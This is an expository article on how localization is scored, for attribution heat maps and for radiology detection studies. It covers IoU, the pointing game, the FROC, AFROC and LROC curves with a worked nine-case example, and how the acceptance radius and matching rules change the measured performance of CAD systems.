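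Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the binarized map classifies correctly, is a poor substitute. At τ = 0.5 it is 26/36 = 0.72, but a blank map would score 24/36 = 0.67. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its new method stood out clearly from its rivals on IoU and pixel F1 but less so on pixel accuracy, which is less sensitive to false positives. But the agreement between IoU and F1 adds little support, because the two always rank methods in the same order on a single image, where F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

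Requiring a high IoU rules out any method that finds only the most distinctive part of an object. If a map highlights a fifth of the duck and nothing else, its IoU is 0.2. The 2016 pointing-game paper, for example, tested two versions of one method. The contrastive version subtracts the evidence against a category from the evidence for it, which narrows the map to the most distinctive part. With the GoogleNet classifier, it scored 85.1% in the pointing game on a standard set of photographs, compared with 79.3% for the plain version. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object with an IoU of at least 0.5, the contrastive version succeeded on only 43.0% of images, compared with 61.3% for the plain version.

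A fixed rule for binarizing can also rule out a high IoU. *READ* (2026), which explains the predictions of video models, computes IoU from the top 25% of the attribution map. If an object fills 5% of a clip, even a map that ranks the whole object above everything else gets an IoU of only 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

### Progress that depended on the cut-off

In weakly supervised object localization, researchers train a classifier on image labels alone and use its attribution map to draw a box around the object. The standard early method, class activation mapping (CAM), dates from 2016. By 2019, its successors had apparently raised accuracy from 49.4% to 62.3% on a set of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

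Choe and colleagues tested CAM and five successors again on three data sets with three classifier architectures. They gave every method the same labelled validation images and 30 random hyperparameter settings to choose from. For the two data sets with boxes, they also gave each method its best score threshold:

MaxBoxAcc(δ) = max over τ of the share of images whose box has IoU ≥ δ

The evaluation used a δ of 0.5, and pixel average precision for the third data set. CAM averaged 63.8%. The best of its successors scored 0.2 points higher and the worst scored 1.1 points lower. Always pointing to the centre of the image scored 52.3%, while a model trained directly on the labelled validation images scored 75.7%.

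Choe and colleagues blame the illusory gains mainly on two practices. Earlier papers used different amounts of labelled data for tuning, and many fixed τ in advance, usually at 0.2. Several of CAM's successors hide the most distinctive parts of objects during training so that the classifier learns to use the rest. This spreads the scores out, which makes the box larger at a fixed τ, but CAM could often have drawn a similar box with a lower τ. The new tests corrected both problems together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

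*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) isolates the effect of how the cut-off τ is chosen. For CAM on the bird photographs, choosing τ on validation images with true boxes instead of on the test set lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 69.2%. When the validation images had rough boxes from an automatic procedure called selective search, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 22.8%. Choosing the best τ on the test set, as Choe and colleagues did, therefore inflates accuracy only slightly if a user will have some properly labelled images, but greatly otherwise.

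Their negative result still holds under a metric that averages over three IoU thresholds. In the version of the table printed in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), CAM comes first with 61.2%, and the method that had been 0.2 points ahead is one point behind. But the result applies only to the methods of that period. The 2024 paper reports 90.2% on the birds for a later method, TS-CAM, which is almost 20 points ahead of CAM there but less than 3 points ahead on ImageNet.

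### Heat maps and radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) includes an estimate of human performance, which is rarely available for photographs. Two radiologists outlined findings for ten conditions. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which provided a human score for both IoU and the pointing game (called hit rate in this field).

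Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven attribution methods. Its mean IoU was on average 24% below the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% below. For individual conditions, whether Grad-CAM outperformed the radiologists could depend on the measure. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists', but its hit rate was not significantly better than theirs on any condition.

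Radiologists often agree on where a finding is but not on its edges. Their hit rate exceeded 0.9 for four conditions, while their highest mean IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. An IoU threshold of 0.75 would therefore reject many expert outlines. Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both hit rate and IoU. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which presents an X-ray classifier, does so using their evaluation code.

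Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular findings. Its 14 × 14 map covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels across. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 66% below.

Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. On 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. The hit rates also depended on which findings they counted. When they counted only findings the classifier had flagged, the convolutional network's hit rate at one hospital rose from 0.541 to 0.687, but the transformer's fell from 0.368 to 0.151.

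They also used a much larger region, the whole chest, to test whether a well-placed map indicates a correct diagnosis. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1, so by this standard nearly every map was in the right place. At the hospital that supplied the training data, enrichment distinguished correct flags from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.484, against 0.646 for the model's confidence). At two hospitals in Vietnam, 56.6% of the network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered this to 50.3%, while keeping only the most confident half lowered it to 42.1%.

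### Different metrics, different winners

Pointing-game scores mean little without a baseline. In 2016, always choosing the centre of the image scored 69.5% on one data set, while one attribution method scored 68.1% with one of the classifiers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on 8 models and tests whether the attribution peak lies in a box around the object. Because the boxes are large, it puts the score for a random point at 0.61. It therefore uses the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline as its main localization metric.

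*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows how much a ranking of attribution methods can depend on the metric. It introduces the Routing Game, a method that traces a prediction back through the network, and compares it with other methods on a vision transformer using 565 images. The table includes four of them. LRP-γ also works backward through the network, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

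| Method | Attribution inside the outline | Pointing game, any tied pixel | Pointing game, one tied pixel | Pointing game, 16-pixel cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| Routing Game | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.888 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |

The Routing Game has the largest share of attribution inside the object's outline, but KernelSHAP scores highest on the usual pointing game by a wide margin. Much of that margin comes from ties, because KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. Typically about 1,000 pixels share the maximum, and the evaluation software counts a hit if any of them is on the object. When one of the tied pixels is picked at random instead, KernelSHAP drops to 0.833 and LRP-γ scores highest. LIME, which also uses superpixels, drops from 0.897 to 0.693.

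Averaging every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels is another way to treat coarse and fine maps alike. This raises LRP-γ's score to 0.968, probably because a single stray pixel can no longer determine the result.

The same disagreement appeared on a second data set. The Routing Game again had the largest share of attribution inside the outline (0.459), and KernelSHAP again scored highest on the usual pointing game (0.793, against 0.562 for the Routing Game).

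Metrics that measure nearly the same thing tend to agree. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) tested methods on three sets of satellite and aerial images. Grad-CAM ranked first on top-k intersection in all three and on rank accuracy in two. Both metrics count how many of the highest-scoring pixels lie inside the region, so these results are weaker evidence for Grad-CAM than ranking first on two unrelated metrics would be.

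### The outline may be the wrong answer

A classifier can use anything in a picture that helps it. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, whose feet are visible in few photographs but which usually appear on water. Water may therefore be better evidence for "duck" than feet are. Any score threshold low enough to include the feet would then also include the water, so no threshold would recover the duck's outline, even if the map measured the strength of the evidence perfectly. In the 2016 paper, a map similarly highlighted a faucet because faucets and sinks often appear together.

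*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a faithful map scores badly if the model relies on context, and an unfaithful map can score well if it happens to highlight the object. A poor score could therefore result from the model, the attribution method or both. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which explained Grad-CAM's results. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use heat maps to detect when a model relies on the wrong regions, because a map that correctly showed those regions would score badly.

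Researchers can test attribution maps without object outlines by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much the model's output falls. On this kind of test, the Routing Game did worse than older methods that placed less of their attribution on the object. Its settings help explain this result. Sharpening its maps raised the share of attribution inside the outline from 0.461 to 0.723, but *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that sharper maps can leave out evidence the network uses. Deletion tests also have a weakness, because an image with missing pixels may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

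### Images with a known answer

Synthetic scenes limit where the evidence can be without altering the image. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, and used a model trained to answer questions about such scenes. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the reference region is that sphere. The background contains no useful information, and a different question about the same image has a different reference region, so a method cannot succeed by highlighting whatever stands out.

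This works best for their 39,761 simple questions. Another 100,000 questions involve counting or comparing objects, and Arras and colleagues say there is no unique way to define the relevant objects for these. They provide three regions for each question, from the objects that the question singles out to every object selected at any step of the reasoning, plus a fourth that contains all the objects in the scene. Mass accuracy can only stay the same or rise as the region grows, so a score means little unless the researcher specifies the region. Even for a simple question, a model may have to inspect other objects to identify the tiny cyan sphere, and attribution to those objects would count as an error.

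Image grids allow a similar test with real photographs. The researcher joins four pictures of different classes into one image, generates the map for one class, such as "zebra", and measures the share of the map that falls in the zebra's quarter. A uniform map scores 0.25. If the classifier relies on grassland to recognise zebras, the map loses no points for highlighting the grassland in that quarter. However, the test is imprecise, because a map that highlights only the sky above the zebra also gets a full score. A classifier trained on single pictures may also behave oddly when given four at once.

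Planted artefacts give attribution maps a much smaller region to match. A researcher might add a coloured square to every training picture of one class, so that the classifier learns to use the square as a shortcut. The researcher can then test whether adding the square to pictures of other classes changes the prediction, and should also remove it from pictures of the original class. If the classifier still recognises many of those pictures, it has learned to use the object as well. A map with all its attribution on the square would then get a perfect score while leaving out part of what the model uses.

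## Free-response and localization ROC analysis

An attribution map scores every pixel, but a radiologist reading a scan reports only the places that look suspicious, and often there are none. Researchers long measured radiologists' performance with ordinary ROC analysis, in which the reader gives each case (one patient's image or set of images) a single rating for how likely it is to show disease anywhere. This method can credit a reader for a mistake. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a tumour in the left lung. The reader overlooks it but gives the image the highest rating because of a harmless shadow in the right lung. The rating counts as a true positive because the patient does have a tumour.

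Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975), in *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, pointed out that a reader's true-positive rate can change if credit also requires the right location. Experts are more likely than novices to give a high rating for the right reason, but ROC analysis ignores location and so treats lucky and well-founded ratings alike. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* explains that this makes the two groups look more similar, so a study needs more readers and cases to tell them apart. Chakraborty (2002), in *Comparison of free-response and ROC analyses in modality comparison studies*, found that an analysis using locations had more statistical power than ROC analysis, mainly because ROC analysis scores some wrong locations as correct.

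### From listening tests to X-rays

Free-response analysis began in hearing research. Egan, Greenberg and Schulman (1961) played listeners two minutes of noise containing several weak tones at random times. The listeners pressed a key whenever they heard a tone, without knowing how many there would be. They called this the method of free response. It has no natural count of the moments when a listener correctly did not press the key, so the usual false-positive rate has no denominator. Miller introduced the free-response ROC (FROC) curve for such tasks in 1969.

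Bunch and colleagues brought the free-response method to radiology in 1977. According to Chakraborty's *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* (2013), they described several ambiguities in using ROC analysis for localization, including the case where a reader misses a lesion and marks a false one in the same image. They also anticipated the curve that Chakraborty named the alternative FROC (AFROC) in 1989. In *Free-response methodology* (1990), Chakraborty and Winter proposed the area under this curve as a natural index of performance.

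Localization ROC (LROC) analysis, which developed alongside these methods, allows only one location per case. Swensson (1996) derived the ROC, LROC, FROC and AFROC curves from a single model in *Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects*.

### Cases, lesions, marks and ratings

In radiology, the sites are lesions. Suppose a study has K₁ controls, which are cases without lesions, and K₂ diseased cases with a total of L lesions. In a free-response study, the reader may place any number of marks on a case and rates each one. A mark is correct if it is close enough to a lesion and false otherwise. The maximum distance allowed is a clinical decision.

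For a score threshold ζ, the fractions needed for the curves are

LLF(ζ) = (lesions with a mark rated at least ζ) / L

NLF(ζ) = (false marks rated at least ζ) / (K₁ + K₂)

FPF(ζ) = (controls with a false mark rated at least ζ) / K₁

FPF1(ζ) = (cases of either kind with a false mark rated at least ζ) / (K₁ + K₂)

LLF stands for lesion localization fraction, NLF for non-lesion localization fraction, and FPF for false-positive fraction. NLF is an average number of marks per case, so unlike LLF and FPF, it can exceed 1.

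The FROC curve plots the lesion localization fraction (LLF) against the non-lesion localization fraction (NLF) as the reporting threshold ζ falls. The AFROC curve plots LLF against the false positive fraction (FPF), so a control with five false marks counts the same as a control with one. AFROC1 replaces FPF with FPF1, which also includes false marks on diseased cases.

The weighted AFROC (wAFROC) replaces LLF with

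wLLF(ζ) = (1/K₂) Σ (weights of the lesions with a mark rated at least ζ)

where the weights within each diseased case add up to 1. This gives every patient equal influence and lets researchers give more weight to the more dangerous lesions. Chakraborty realised how much this could matter after hearing from a researcher who worked with bone scans, where one patient may have a few lesions and another a hundred.

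Each of these curves except the FROC curve ends with a straight line from the last observed point to (1, 1). The area under the AFROC curve is then the chance that a randomly chosen lesion has a higher rating than every mark on a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. Lesions and controls without marks get a rating of minus infinity.

### Nine cases worked by hand

Chakraborty's textbook chapter *Empirical plots from FROC data* includes a fictitious data set with four controls and five diseased cases. Some ratings can be negative because only their order matters.

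| Case | Lesions | Correct marks | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Control 2 | 0 | none | 0.5 |
| Control 3 | 0 | none | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Control 4 | 0 | none | −0.3 |
| Diseased 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Diseased 2 | 1 | −0.2 | none |
| Diseased 3 | 2 | 1.6 | none |
| Diseased 4 | 2 | 3.0, 2.0 | none |
| Diseased 5 | 3 | 2.5, 1.0, 1.0 | none |

The reader found eight of the nine lesions and made five false marks. The missed lesion is in diseased case 3 and has a weight of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the lesion the reader found there. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 in diseased case 4 (in the order of the ratings) and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in diseased case 5. Lowering the threshold from the top gives these points:

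| Threshold | LLF | wLLF | NLF | FPF | FPF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4/9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4/9 | 0.30 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 0.9 | 7/9 | 0.62 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 0.5 | 7/9 | 0.62 | 4/9 | 2/4 | 3/9 |
| −0.2 | 8/9 | 0.82 | 4/9 | 2/4 | 3/9 |
| −0.3 | 8/9 | 0.82 | 5/9 | 3/4 | 4/9 |

Between thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, the reader's three false marks on controls add 3/9 to NLF, but they affect only two controls and so add 2/4 to FPF. Each area is a sum of rectangles, plus the area under the final straight line where there is one:

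FROC = (1/9)(4/9) + (3/9)(7/9) + (1/9)(8/9) = 0.407

AFROC = (2/4)(7/9) + (1/4)(8/9) + (1/4)(8/9 + 1)/2 = 0.847

wAFROC = (2/4)(0.62) + (1/4)(0.82) + (1/4)(0.82 + 1)/2 = 0.743

AFROC1 = (1/9)(4/9) + (2/9)(7/9) + (1/9)(8/9) + (5/9)(8/9 + 1)/2 = 0.846

The weighted area is lower than the AFROC area for two reasons. Diseased case 5, where the reader found every lesion, contains three of the nine lesions but contributes only one fifth of the weighted total. The missed lesion is also an important one. If all lesions within a case had equal weights, the weighted area would be 0.813, so the importance of the missed lesion causes most of the drop.

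The AFROC and AFROC1 areas are nearly equal here only because two effects happen to roughly offset each other. AFROC1 also counts false marks on diseased cases, so the highly rated false mark on diseased case 1 lowers its area, while the absence of false marks on the other four diseased cases raises it.

AFROC1 is useful when a study has few or no controls. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of low-dose CT scans, had so few normal cases that its detection analysis counted false marks on all cases. Its classification analysis counted only false marks on normal cases. However, including diseased cases can make the result depend on how common disease is in the sample. Chakraborty also considers a false mark less harmful on a diseased patient than on a healthy one, because the follow-up examination may reveal the real cancer.

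### One forced mark per case

In an LROC study, the reader rates the whole case and marks the single most suspicious location. The reader must mark a location even if nothing looks suspicious. In *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (Lin and Gifford, 2026), for example, four people rated simulated images and marked a lesion position on each, although half the images had no lesion.

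A computer model can follow the same rule. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction Methods for Photoacoustic Computed Tomography* (2026), a mathematical observer calculates a score t_ℓ for each candidate location ℓ, then reports

rating = max t_ℓ over all ℓ

location = the ℓ with the highest t_ℓ

The LROC curve plots FPF on the horizontal axis, as in ordinary ROC analysis. The vertical axis is the fraction of diseased cases that are rated at least ζ and marked in the right place. At the lowest threshold, every case is rated high enough, so every control is a false positive, but diseased cases marked in the wrong place still don't count. The curve therefore ends at the overall rate of correct localization, which may be well below 1.

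Keeping only the highest-rated mark on each of the nine cases gives an approximate LROC curve. Control 1 has no mark, so assume that a forced one would have had the lowest rating. The top mark is correct on every diseased case except diseased 1, where the reader rated a false mark at 1.5 and the lesion at only 0.9. The areas are

ROC = (2/4)(4/5) + (2/4)(5/5) = 0.90

LROC = (2/4)(3/5) + (2/4)(4/5) = 0.70

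and the LROC curve ends at a height of 4/5. The whole difference comes from diseased case 1. Its rating of 1.5 is higher than all four controls' ratings, so it wins 4 of the 20 comparisons between diseased cases and controls in ROC analysis and none in LROC analysis.

LROC also has a different chance level. A reader who guesses among M equally likely locations is right 1/M of the time, so the curve runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1/M) and has an area of 1/(2M). With 10 possible locations, the area is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for ordinary ROC.

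Swensson's model connects the two areas. It assumes that the reader's rating and location both depend on the most suspicious finding, that the location is correct only if that finding is the lesion, and that a lesion doesn't make normal findings look more or less suspicious. Let T be the suspicion of the lesion, N′ that of the most suspicious normal finding on the same image, and N that of the most suspicious finding on a control. The LROC area is the chance that T is the largest of the three. The ROC area is the chance that either T or N′ is the largest. If the three are independent, N and N′ are equally likely to be the largest, so

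ROC area = (1 + LROC area) / 2

An LROC area of 0.70 would predict an ROC area of 0.85. The nine cases give an ROC area of 0.90, but they are too few to test the prediction, and three of the five diseased cases break the rule of one lesion per case.

That rule is the main limitation of LROC. *Assessment of the Carotid Bodies in Magnetic Resonance* satisfied it by treating each side of the neck as a separate location. *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm* (2021) instead counts a liver scan as correct if the top-ranked box finds any of its lesions. A program that finds one of five tumours then does as well on that scan as one that finds all five, so the paper also uses FROC analysis.

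### Unmarked locations and the number of lesions

Researchers know where the lesions are, so they can count the ones a reader failed to mark, but they can't count the normal places that the reader found slightly suspicious and decided not to mark. Dividing the area of the image by the area of a lesion doesn't give this number, because lesions vary in size and readers don't attend equally to every part of an image.

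Chakraborty once thought that a reader who kept lowering the threshold would eventually fill the image with false marks. Real data did not fit this, and in the later "radiological search model" each case has a finite number of suspicious places, sometimes zero. Nobody can tell from the marks alone how far right a reader's FROC curve would extend if the reader reported every suspicious place.

| Curve | Unmarked lesions | Cases with no marks | Number of lesions |
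|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | no effect if another mark has a higher rating | lowest rating | makes no difference |
| FROC | misses | add only to the number of cases | any, with equal weight per lesion |
| AFROC | lowest rating | lowest rating for controls | any, with equal weight per lesion |
| wAFROC | lowest rating | lowest rating for controls | any, with equal weight per diseased case |
| AFROC1 | lowest rating | lowest false-mark rating for all such cases | any, with equal weight per lesion |
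| LROC | misses | not allowed | one per case |

### The case against FROC area

Because the FROC curve has no fixed right-hand limit, a reader can increase the area under it by making more false marks. Suppose the reader adds one false mark, rated −1, to each of the nine cases. The right-hand end of the curve moves from 5/9 to 14/9 false marks per case, and the area under it rises from 0.41 to 1.30, but the AFROC area falls from 0.847 to 0.833.

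For the same reason, a perfect reader, who marks every lesion and nothing else, has a vertical FROC curve with an area of zero, the same area as a reader who makes only false marks. In *The FROC should not be used to measure performance*, Chakraborty adds that one cannot average these two readers' curves, because they have no common range on the horizontal axis. The perfect reader's AFROC area is 1, and the other reader's is 0 if that reader marks every control.

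The problem also appears in real data. Chakraborty compared FROC, AFROC and ROC areas for four readers using five imaging methods. Across the 20 reader-method combinations, AFROC area rose with ROC area (R² = 0.73), while FROC area was almost unrelated to it (R² = 0.03), with a slightly negative trend. The combination with the largest FROC area (0.479) had an AFROC area of 0.723, lower than the 0.791 for the combination with the smallest FROC area (0.099).

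FROC area is unsuitable for ranking readers because it gives the best and worst possible readers the same score. This objection doesn't depend on using ROC area as the standard, which is awkward because these other curves exist to check locations and ROC area doesn't.

Many researchers calculate the area only up to a chosen number of false marks per case. *Gravity Network for end-to-end small lesion detection* (2023) calculates the area up to 10 false positives per image and divides by 10, so that the score lies between 0 and 1. A reader then cannot gain by adding marks beyond the limit, but the choice of limit affects the score. For the nine cases, the same calculation gives 0.44 with a limit of 1/9 and 0.73 with a limit of 5/9. A limit of 1 would require extrapolation, since this reader's curve stops at 5/9. Setting the limit at the end of the shortest curve in a study would avoid extrapolation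 but discard data from every other reader.

Another common summary is the average sensitivity at several fixed false-positive rates. *Tumor Detection, Segmentation and Classification Challenge on Automated 3D Breast Ultrasound* (2025) reports averages of 0.847, 0.770 and 0.730 for the best three teams. This summary has the same problem when a reader makes too few false marks to reach one of the chosen rates.

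Chakraborty allows FROC comparisons when both curves cover the same range, which may happen with two versions of a computer program but rarely with radiologists. Software competitions can come close to meeting this condition, because entrants can usually report more low-scoring locations. Average sensitivity seems a reasonable measure for these competitions if the organisers choose the false-positive rates in advance and every entrant's curve reaches all of them. It would be a poor way to compare a cautious radiologist with a program that marks ten places on every scan.

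### Why an AFROC area of 0.5 is not chance

In ordinary ROC analysis, random ratings give an expected area of 0.5. In AFROC analysis, a reader who marks random places on every case will get an area close to 0 if the lesions are small, because every control will have a false mark and almost no lesion will have a correct one.

A reader who marks nothing gets 0.5. Every lesion and every control has the same rating of minus infinity, so every comparison is a tie. The curve is just the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which looks like the chance line on an ROC plot but means something different. More generally, the area under the final straight line is

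(1 − FPF_end)(1 + LLF_end) / 2

where FPF_end and LLF_end are the values at the last observed point. With no marks, both are zero and the area is 1/2.

Chakraborty defends this score with the example of an expert who cannot see the very faint lesions in some patients but deserves credit for correctly seeing nothing suspicious in the healthy ones. But someone who never looked at the images would also get 0.5, and we could not tell the two apart from their marks. A reader who found every lesion but gave an even higher rating to a false mark on 60% of the controls would get only 0.4. An AFROC area is therefore easier to interpret alongside the fraction of lesions found.

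### Confidence intervals and a lung-scan program

Researchers still disagree about which summary to use. In *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, Sun, Liu and Zhou treat full curves, areas and sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate as equally important for different purposes. They argue that clinics have to limit false positives, so sensitivity at a fixed rate is easy to interpret and suits evaluations for a particular use. In response to similar arguments, Chakraborty says that the steep left part of a curve mostly reflects easy lesions that every reader finds.

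Sun and colleagues assume that a program marks each lesion with probability p and makes a Poisson-distributed number of false marks on each control, with mean λ. The ratings of correct marks have the cumulative distribution G, and the ratings of false marks on controls have the distribution F. If all of these are independent, the chance that a control has a false mark rated above ζ is

FPF(ζ) = 1 − exp(−λ(1 − F(ζ)))

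Setting this equal to a chosen rate q and solving for the threshold gives the sensitivity at that rate:

LLF at q = p(1 − G(ζ_q)), where F(ζ_q) = 1 + ln(1 − q)/λ

They estimate p, λ and the two distributions by maximum likelihood, which gives a smooth curve and confidence intervals for both the sensitivity and the AFROC area. In simulations with 10,000 data sets per setting, their 95% intervals for the area contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time and were about 3% to 6% shorter than bootstrap intervals. However, the simulated data followed the model's assumptions closely, and even the test with related ratings used a correlation of only about 0.08 between marks on the same case.

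Sun and colleagues also applied the method to a program that finds lung lesions. The data covered 344 people, 120 of whom had a total of 201 lesions larger than 5 mm. The AFROC area was 0.896, with a 95% interval from 0.865 to 0.926. The usual calculation from the observed points gave almost the same result, 0.900.

The program made an average of 0.272 false marks per control, so under the model about 76% of controls had none. By the formula for the area, at least 0.70 of the 0.896 therefore lies under the final straight line. This part depends only on how many controls had no marks and how many lesions the program marked at any rating, so the total area is a poor measure of how well the ratings distinguish lesions from false marks.

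The same 76% limits the choice of q. The program's false-positive fraction can't exceed about 0.24 at any threshold, so its sensitivity at a fraction of 0.3 is undefined. The AFROC curve's horizontal axis has a fixed limit, unlike the FROC curve's, but a reader's curve may still not reach a chosen point on that axis.

The program also made far more false marks on people with lesions, 0.775 on average. The AFROC area leaves out these marks, and the FROC curve would average the two groups together, giving 0.45 per person, which describes neither group. Sun and colleagues therefore report the average number of false marks on people with lesions alongside the AFROC area, with a joint confidence region for the two.

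## How radiologists decide that a mark is close enough

The marks in Chakraborty's nine cases were already sorted into correct and false. In a real study, researchers must sort the marks themselves, usually by measuring how far each one is from the centre of the nearest lesion. The acceptance radius is the greatest distance at which a mark counts as correct. Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms (2007), in *Spatial Localization Accuracy of Radiologists in Free-Response Studies*, call the choice of radius arbitrary and point out that it makes FROC curves from different studies hard to compare.

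### How the radius moves the curve

The choice of radius can change how many marks count as correct. In one example, readers made 15 marks on images that contain one lesion each. They made seven of the marks because they saw the lesion, and eight because something else looked like one. One possible radius includes three of the seven and one of the eight, so the researcher would count four correct marks and 11 false ones. The next larger radius includes six more marks, so the researcher would count ten correct and five false.

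Suppose that there are 20 images and no two marks are near the same lesion. The points on the FROC plot are then

smaller radius: 11/20 = 0.55 false marks per image, 4/20 = 0.20 of lesions found

larger radius: 5/20 = 0.25 false marks per image, 10/20 = 0.50 of lesions found

true performance: 8/20 = 0.40 false marks per image, 7/20 = 0.35 of lesions found

The smaller radius makes the readers look worse than they are on both axes, and the larger one makes them look better. With L lesions and K images, each mark that changes from false to correct moves the point up by 1/L and left by 1/K, unless another mark has already found that lesion.

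Li, Engelmann and colleagues (2007), in *True Detection versus "Accidental" Marking of Cancers by CAD on Chest Radiographs*, measured this effect in computer-aided detection (CAD), where a program marks suspicious places for a radiologist to check. They ran a program on 34 chest X-rays, each with a lung cancer that the original report had not mentioned. The program drew a 5-cm circle around each suspicious place, about four per image. Diagnostic Imaging's *Software Criteria For Defining Marks As True, False* gives the results under three rules:

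| A mark is correct if | Cancers found | False marks per image |
|---|---|---|
| its centre is inside the cancer | 26% | 3.6 |
| the whole cancer is inside the circle | 41% | 3.4 |
| any part of the cancer is inside the circle | 53% | 3.3 |

The loosest rule doubles the program's sensitivity but lowers its false marks by only 8%. Both changes come from reclassifying about nine false marks as correct. With 34 cancers and 34 images, each reclassified mark raises sensitivity by 1/34 and lowers the average number of false marks per image by 1/34. The second change is proportionally smaller because the program makes so many false marks.

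The appropriate rule depends on the question. A radiologist who checks everything inside a circle may notice a cancer near its edge, so the looser rules are reasonable for judging whether the program is useful as a prompt. But a match under those rules is poor evidence that the program recognised the cancer, because a large circle can include one by chance.

### Scoring rules in computer-aided detection

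Researchers were already studying this problem in mammography by the late 1990s. Nishikawa and Yarusso published a paper in 1998 on how the choice of cases and the scoring protocol affect CAD's measured performance. In *Evaluating the performance of detection algorithms in digital mammography* (1999), Kallergi, Carney and Gaviria complained that researchers reported little about how they had counted true and false positives. They tested several ways of counting and found that the choice could make an algorithm look better or worse than it was.

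The rule that gave Kallergi and colleagues the most realistic results requires the detected area to be between half and four times the true area. The upper limit prevents a program from succeeding by marking half the breast. It is still quite generous, since a mark that contains the whole lesion and is four times its size has an IoU of only 0.25. For clusters of calcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits, the program must find at least three true calcifications within 1 cm², each less than √2 cm from its nearest neighbour. Kallergi and colleagues also wanted researchers to report whether a program had found all or only part of an abnormality, which a single true-positive rate cannot show.

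A change of matching rule is a bigger problem if it affects some programs more than others. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Practice toward standardized performance testing of computer-aided detection algorithms for pulmonary nodule*, using ten developers' programs on CT scans of 593 patients with 6,109 lung nodules in total. The programs drew a box around each suspected nodule. Mean recall was 54.7% when the centre of the box had to lie inside the nodule, and 55.4% when it had to be closer to the nodule's centre than the nodule's average radius. It fell to 40.4% when the box had to cover more than half of the reference box, and mean precision fell from about 38% to 28%.

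The two rules based on centres are nearly interchangeable on average. Switching from the rule that the centre must lie inside the nodule to the overlap rule, however, reduced one program's true positives by 59% and slightly increased another's. The result of comparing those two programs could therefore easily depend on the rule.

Box size is one possible reason. A box three pixels wide in the middle of a nodule five pixels wide is perfectly centred but covers only 36% (9/25) of the nodule's box. Errors of this size matter because about 70% of the nodules were less than 4 mm across and each pixel covered 0.5 to 0.9 mm. A program that draws oversized boxes benefits, because this overlap rule, unlike Kallergi and colleagues', has no upper limit. *Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization* uses a much lower overlap cut-off of 10%, measured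 by volume.

### Basing the radius on readers' errors

Researchers can base the radius on measurements of how accurately readers place their marks, instead of choosing it by convention. In *On the choice of acceptance radius in free-response observer performance studies* (2013), Haygood, Ryan and colleagues asked 21 radiologists to read 80 chest X-rays, half of which contained nodules. The researchers located the centre of each nodule, counted the marks at increasing distances from it, and compared marks with the nodules' borders by eye.

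Most marks were close to a nodule's centre, but the spread grew with nodule size. At least 70% were within 10 pixels for small nodules, 20 for medium ones and 30 for large ones. A reader can click anywhere on a large nodule and still be pointing at it, so a radius that suited the small nodules would reject many correct marks on the large ones. Haygood and colleagues therefore recommend basing the radius on the larger abnormalities.

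For their data, this meant a radius of 50 pixels, which would have captured all but two of the marks inside a nodule's border. But a circle with that radius has 25 times the area of one with a radius of 10 pixels, so a stray mark near a small nodule is much more likely to count as correct. This hardly mattered in this study, where only one of the 72 marks they inspected within 50 pixels of a nodule's centre was outside the nodule.

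The same radius might work less well elsewhere. A program that makes several false marks per image is more likely to place one near a small nodule by chance. If an image contains many nodules, as in the CT scans with an average of about ten per patient, large circles may also overlap, and the researcher then needs a rule for deciding which lesion a mark matches. Adjusting the radius to each lesion's size reduces both problems but requires measuring every lesion reliably.

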